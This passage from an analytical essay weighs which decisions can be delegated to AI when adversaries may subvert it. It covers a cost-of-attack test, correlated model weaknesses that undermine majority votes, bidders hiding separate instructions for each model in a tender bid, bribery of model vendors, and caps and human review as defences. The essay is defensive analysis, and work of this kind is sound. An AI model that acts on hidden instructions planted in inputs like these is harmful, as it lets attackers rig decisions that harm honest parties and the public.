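Independence is a poor assumption for models that learned from similar data. If each model still has a 10% chance of failing, but half of that comes from a weakness they all share, the attack beats three models 5.8% of the time, about twice the rate in the table. Adding more models cannot bring this rate below 5%, because the shared weakness makes them all fail together.

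The Gray Swan results suggest that models often share weaknesses. In that contest, attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also fooled other models 44% to 81% of the time. If the city added two such models to Opus 4.5 and took a majority vote, a bidder's attack that worked on Opus 4.5 would win the vote 69% to 96% of the time, even if the two added models failed independently. The bidder could also rehearse against all three models and hide a separate instruction for each in the same bid.

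If a different company runs each model, a bidder could bribe the companies instead of attacking the models. The bidder could use Dal Bó's scheme and promise each company full compensation only if its vote is decisive. If all three companies accept, no single vote is decisive, so the bidder pays almost nothing. Keeping the votes secret from outsiders would make that promise harder to use, though auditors would still need to see them. If one company ran all three models, there would be no need for a vote between companies, but one employee with access to the scores could then decide the tender.

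## Which decisions should not be delegated to an AI?

Audits, delays and votes between models all make attacks less profitable, but for some decisions no affordable mix of them is enough. Turning round the condition for a profitable attack gives a test for finding those decisions. An organisation should let an AI decide alone only if, for every adversary able to carry out an attack,

cost of the attack + expected penalty > ΔP × V

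or if the loss from a wrong decision would be small, visible and reversible.

The test has to cover every workable attack, because the cheapest attack may not be the most profitable. If V is €10 million, an attack that costs €20,000 and raises a bidder's chances by 0.1 percentage points brings in €10,000 on average, so it isn't worth using. An attack that costs €500,000 and raises the bidder's chances by 40 percentage points brings in €4 million on average.

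The exception depends on what the AI's owner or the public would lose, not on V. A shopping site can let an AI rank kettles even if some sellers cheat, because customers notice a bad kettle and can return it. The shop's refund agent doesn't qualify for the exception, even at $50 a refund, because the fraud stayed hidden for 10,000 claims.

Since the inputs are partly guesses, a cautious owner would compare the cost of an attack with the high end of the expected gain. For the national procurement system, that is about €130 million rather than €25 million.

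### What makes a decision fail

If the defence stays the same, the test sets a maximum for the stakes. In the original tram example, the maximum is a €50 million contract, at which cheating only breaks even. A maximum is much harder to set when the adversary wants something other than money, as a state at war does.

A decision is also riskier to delegate to an AI if one party would take most of the gain from subverting it. When many parties share the gain, free-riding discourages attacks just as it discourages lobbying. A firm that expects to gain €40 million from a €2 million attack will pay for it, but if 100 firms share that gain equally, each gets only €400,000 and none will pay for the attack alone.

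Permanent decisions make better targets because the owner can't take back any of V. Decisions are also better targets when nobody discovers the errors. A lender learns within months that it approved a bad loan if the borrower defaults, but it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. When errors stay hidden, an attacker can keep using the same weakness with little fear of punishment, and the owner has no record from which to estimate ΔP.

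If everyone uses the same system, an attacker can pay for one attack and profit from it many times. Suppose 500 towns each award a €2 million contract, and V is €200,000 for each contract. At a ΔP of 0.40, the expected gain from rigging one contract is €80,000, too little to justify a €500,000 attack. If all 500 towns use the same AI and the attack works on every copy, the expected gain is €40 million, shared between the attacker and the builders who buy the method.

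### Six decisions

Small benefit claims can add up to a large sum. If a criminal group got 5,000 false claims of €500 a month past a national system for six months, V would be €15 million. Random checks and a limit on how quickly the system pays new claimants can reduce this amount, and the agency may recover some of the money. Hardly anyone would pay to have a stranger's claim refused, so attackers will mostly try to get false claims approved. But a family can lose its home before anyone corrects a wrongful refusal. An AI could therefore approve ordinary claims within limits and pass any proposed refusal to a person.

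Consumer credit is similar, and the lender has good reason to pay for defence because it bears the loss. A €5,000 loan could pass the test, but a €50 million loan to a sham company probably couldn't, because the borrower may have moved the money abroad before missing a payment.

A central bank can reverse an interest-rate decision at its next meeting, but a trader can profit from the decision long before then. If an unexpected quarter-point cut raised the price of two-year government bonds by 0.4%, a trader with a €10 billion position in them would make €40 million in minutes. Like the gamblers on Polymarket, traders can set V by choosing how much to bet. Economists can argue for years about whether a rate was right, so a manipulated decision might never stand out.

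In criminal cases, much of V is the value of staying out of prison. If a defendant would pay €200,000 to avoid each year in prison and could get either two years or seven, V is €1 million. A gang leader might pay far more. An appeal can shorten a sentence but can't give back the years already served. A lenient sentence looks like a mistake only if the offender is later caught for another crime.

The decision to use nuclear weapons meets none of the criteria for delegation. An enemy planning a first strike would gain enormously if it could stop the system from detecting the attack. A third country might want the system to report an attack that wasn't happening. Neither gain can be valued in money, the damage would be permanent, and there is no record of similar decisions to learn from.

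| Decision | Who would pay to sway it | Can the owner undo it? | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit claims | Organised fraudsters | Partly | Approvals can pass with low limits |
| Consumer credit | Fraudulent borrowers | Partly | Small loans can pass |
| Public tenders | Bidders and their suppliers | At a high cost once work starts | Fails above a ceiling |
| Central-bank rates | Traders, governments | Yes, but traders keep their profits | Fails |
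| Criminal sentences | Defendants, criminal groups | Not the time served | Fails for serious crimes |
| Nuclear weapons | States | No | Fails |

### Limits that apply whatever the cost

Some people would keep certain decisions in human hands even if an AI passed the test. They argue that a person facing prison is owed a judgment from someone who can explain it and answer for it. A rule that always reserves these decisions for humans also doesn't depend on an estimate of V, which could be wrong by a factor of ten. Even one such error would be unacceptable in a decision about a nuclear launch.

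Governments have adopted versions of this view. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was a political commitment, and no inspections check whether either side keeps it.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), set out in full in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), gives people a right not to face a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

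The right to human review offers little protection against subversion, because it belongs to the person whom the decision concerns. A borrower whose false documents fooled a bank's AI won't ask for a human to review the case. The right also doesn't protect the three honest companies that lose a rigged tender, because it covers only natural persons.

The article may still change. *The Digital Omnibus*, from the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise draft among EU governments dropped a proposal to weaken the article. In October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on the wider reform.

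The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to understand such a system's limits, override its output and stop it. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 for the Act's main list of high-risk uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025; timeline updated October 2026). The original date was August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed it, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

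The Act's list of high-risk AI systems, which Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) reproduces in its original form, includes benefit claims, credit scores, the risk of reoffending and assistance to judges, but not public tenders or interest rates. The Act classifies systems by the harm they could do to people's health, safety and rights, so a decision can be worth a lot of money to an attacker and still not be on the list. The credit entry exempts AI that detects financial fraud, which is the system a fraudulent borrower most needs to fool.

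### Comparing the AI with a person

People can be cheap to corrupt, as the Peruvian judges and the Brazilian technician were. If an official would rig the tram tender for €50,000, keeping the AI out of the decision does not protect the tender. On this view, a city should apply the cost test to both the official and the AI, and give the decision to whichever is harder to subvert.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that a person should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if they would come to share its preferences after learning what it believes and wants. The requirement is weaker for a particular type of decision. Their examples show that an agent with different goals can still be the better choice if it knows more or has better options.

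In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. She could instead let Bob decide, after he learns one of the two values that aren't in the box. If he wanted the same things as she does, she would get 2.33 on average. But Bob's own payoff from opening the box is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, with equal probability. Letting him decide therefore gets her only 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself.

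Chance determines Bob's bias in that example. Suppose instead that Bob shares Alice's goals, but the owner of the box, who pays whatever Alice wins and keeps whatever she loses, may have bribed him. Bob can do the most damage by opening the box only when he knows that it doesn't contain the 8, which leaves Alice with an average loss of 0.33. She should delegate only if the chance of a bribe is below one in eight:

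2.33 − 2.67 × (chance of a bribe) > 2

If the payoffs are in euros, the owner gains €2.67 from corrupting Bob and probably won't bother. If they are in millions of euros, the owner gains €2.67 million, and the chance that someone has corrupted Bob is much higher, while Alice's limit is still one in eight. She may therefore be right to trust an AI with small payoffs but not with large ones, even if the AI hasn't changed.

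Alice could try to learn from experience, but trial and error helps less as the stakes rise (Herrmann et al.). It helps even less against an adversary who ignores the small decisions and waits for a big one.

Whether a person or an AI is cheaper to subvert also depends on how many decisions the attacker wants to influence. Suppose each judge would shorten a sentence for a €10,000 bribe, while an attack on a sentencing AI costs €200,000 to develop. Bribing the judge is cheaper for one defendant, but a gang with more than 20 members on trial before different judges would spend less by attacking the AI, provided the attack works in every court.

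### Capping what the AI controls

A cap keeps some of the benefits of delegation while limiting the damage. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies how much freedom to give an AI that might share its user's goals or have exactly the opposite ones. The paper describes medical treatment, but its model also fits lending. Suppose 900 people apply for loans and 400 of them would repay. The lender earns €1,000 on each repaid loan and loses €1,000 on each default.

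If the AI can use any information and approves 400 loans, the lender makes €400,000 at best and loses €400,000 at worst. Approving half as many loans halves both figures. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when the AI's information is unrestricted, changing the number of approvals can't improve the trade-off between possible gain and possible loss.

Restricting the information the lender provides can improve the arrangement. Suppose the lender provides only data that might pick out borrowers who are certain to repay but could never identify a group in which fewer than a third would repay. If it makes 150 loans, the lender earns €150,000 at best. At worst, 50 borrowers repay and 100 default, and the lender loses €50,000. A lender who gave the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8 would reject the first arrangement and accept this one.

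Fudenberg and Liang treat that weight as a fixed preference. If an adversary has to pay to corrupt the AI, the worst case becomes more likely as the potential gain grows, and capping what the AI can approve can do more than their result suggests. Suppose a fraudster gains €1,000 from each bad loan and an attack costs €100,000. The attack is profitable if the AI can approve 400 loans but not if it can approve only 90, so the lower cap prevents the attack instead of just reducing the damage. The cap has to cover every loan the fraudster could obtain before someone noticed, including loans from other lenders that use the same AI. It can't prevent a fault that arose by accident in training, because such a fault doesn't depend on anyone profiting from it.

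An adversary's gain can also be much larger than the harm the cap is meant to limit. In an earlier version of the model, in Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025), the AI reports how likely a treatment is to help different patients. If the treatment would help half of them, an AI with data that separates 1% of patients from the rest could get a doctor to treat either the 1% or the other 99%. Patients as a whole would lose very little, because the treatment does harm about as often as it helps, but the company that sells it could gain almost the entire market.

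Caps are little use for decisions that are hard to divide. The city has to choose one builder for the tram line, whether or not someone has rigged the scores. A central bank could limit its AI to quarter-point changes, but the trader needed only a quarter-point change to make €40 million.

### When the AI only advises

Another approach is to let the AI recommend and a person decide. The AI contributes its knowledge, and the person can notice what the AI missed. For example, a hidden instruction that fools a model may look absurd to an official who reads it. *Recital 61* of the AI Act takes this approach for courts, where AI may support judges but the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity".

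How well human review protects a decision depends on how often the reviewer catches a bad recommendation. Suppose an official rescores the tram bids whenever the AI's ranking looks suspicious, which returns a cheating firm to the 25% chance of winning it would have had without cheating. Cheating on the tram tender brings in, on average, twice what it costs, including penalties, so the official has to catch half of all rigged rankings to make it unprofitable. On a €1 billion contract, cheating brings in 20 times what it costs, so the official has to catch 95%.

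If people nearly always follow a system's advice, adversaries will target that system. In the CJEU case, a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The court held that producing the score counts as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on a finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". A fraudster who knew this could concentrate on the score.

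EU regulators recognise that an adviser can have this much influence. The European Commission's examples of high-risk uses include AI that drafts judgments for a judge, and AI that flags suspicious benefit claims, even though a human case handler then takes over. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty is hard to enforce, and that by focusing on the companies that supply AI, the Act neglects how a system's design and setting cause the bias.

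If an official can reverse an AI's ranking of bids without explanation, a bidder can also bribe the official instead of subverting the AI. It would be better for the official to score the bids before seeing the AI's ranking, and for a second official to settle any disagreement. A bidder would then have to corrupt two of the three. The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing and border control.

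These precautions take time, which a leader facing a possible nuclear attack may not have. The Biden-Xi statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the warnings that inform it. A president with a few minutes to decide, and only an AI's warning that missiles are on the way, has almost no basis for disagreeing with it.

### Where the positions part

The four positions largely agree on the easiest and hardest cases. All are compatible with letting an AI approve small benefit claims within limits and leave refusals to a person. None gives a good reason to let an AI launch nuclear weapons. Even someone who wants to give that decision to whichever makes fewer mistakes, the AI or a person, has no safe way to compare them.

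People disagree most about whether an AI should decide criminal sentences. Those who think punishment needs a human judge would refuse to delegate it even if every judge in the country took bribes. Those who would compare the AI with the existing judges would consider using one in that country, and those who would cap the stakes of an AI's decisions might let it set small fines. If the test is whether attackers would spend enough to subvert the AI, it could set small fines but not long prison terms, because every criminal group in the country would have a reason to help pay for an attack on a single sentencing system.

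The comparison with people matters more for tenders, because losing bidders mainly want an honest result and have less reason to care whether a human produced it. A city with corrupt officials could reasonably let an AI award contracts below the ceiling. Above the ceiling, neither an AI nor a single official is safe, and the city would do better to split the contract or require several independent approvals. Interest rate decisions are harder to split. Many central banks already make them by committee, and an AI could advise the members after they have recorded their own views, so fooling the AI wouldn't be enough to move the rate.
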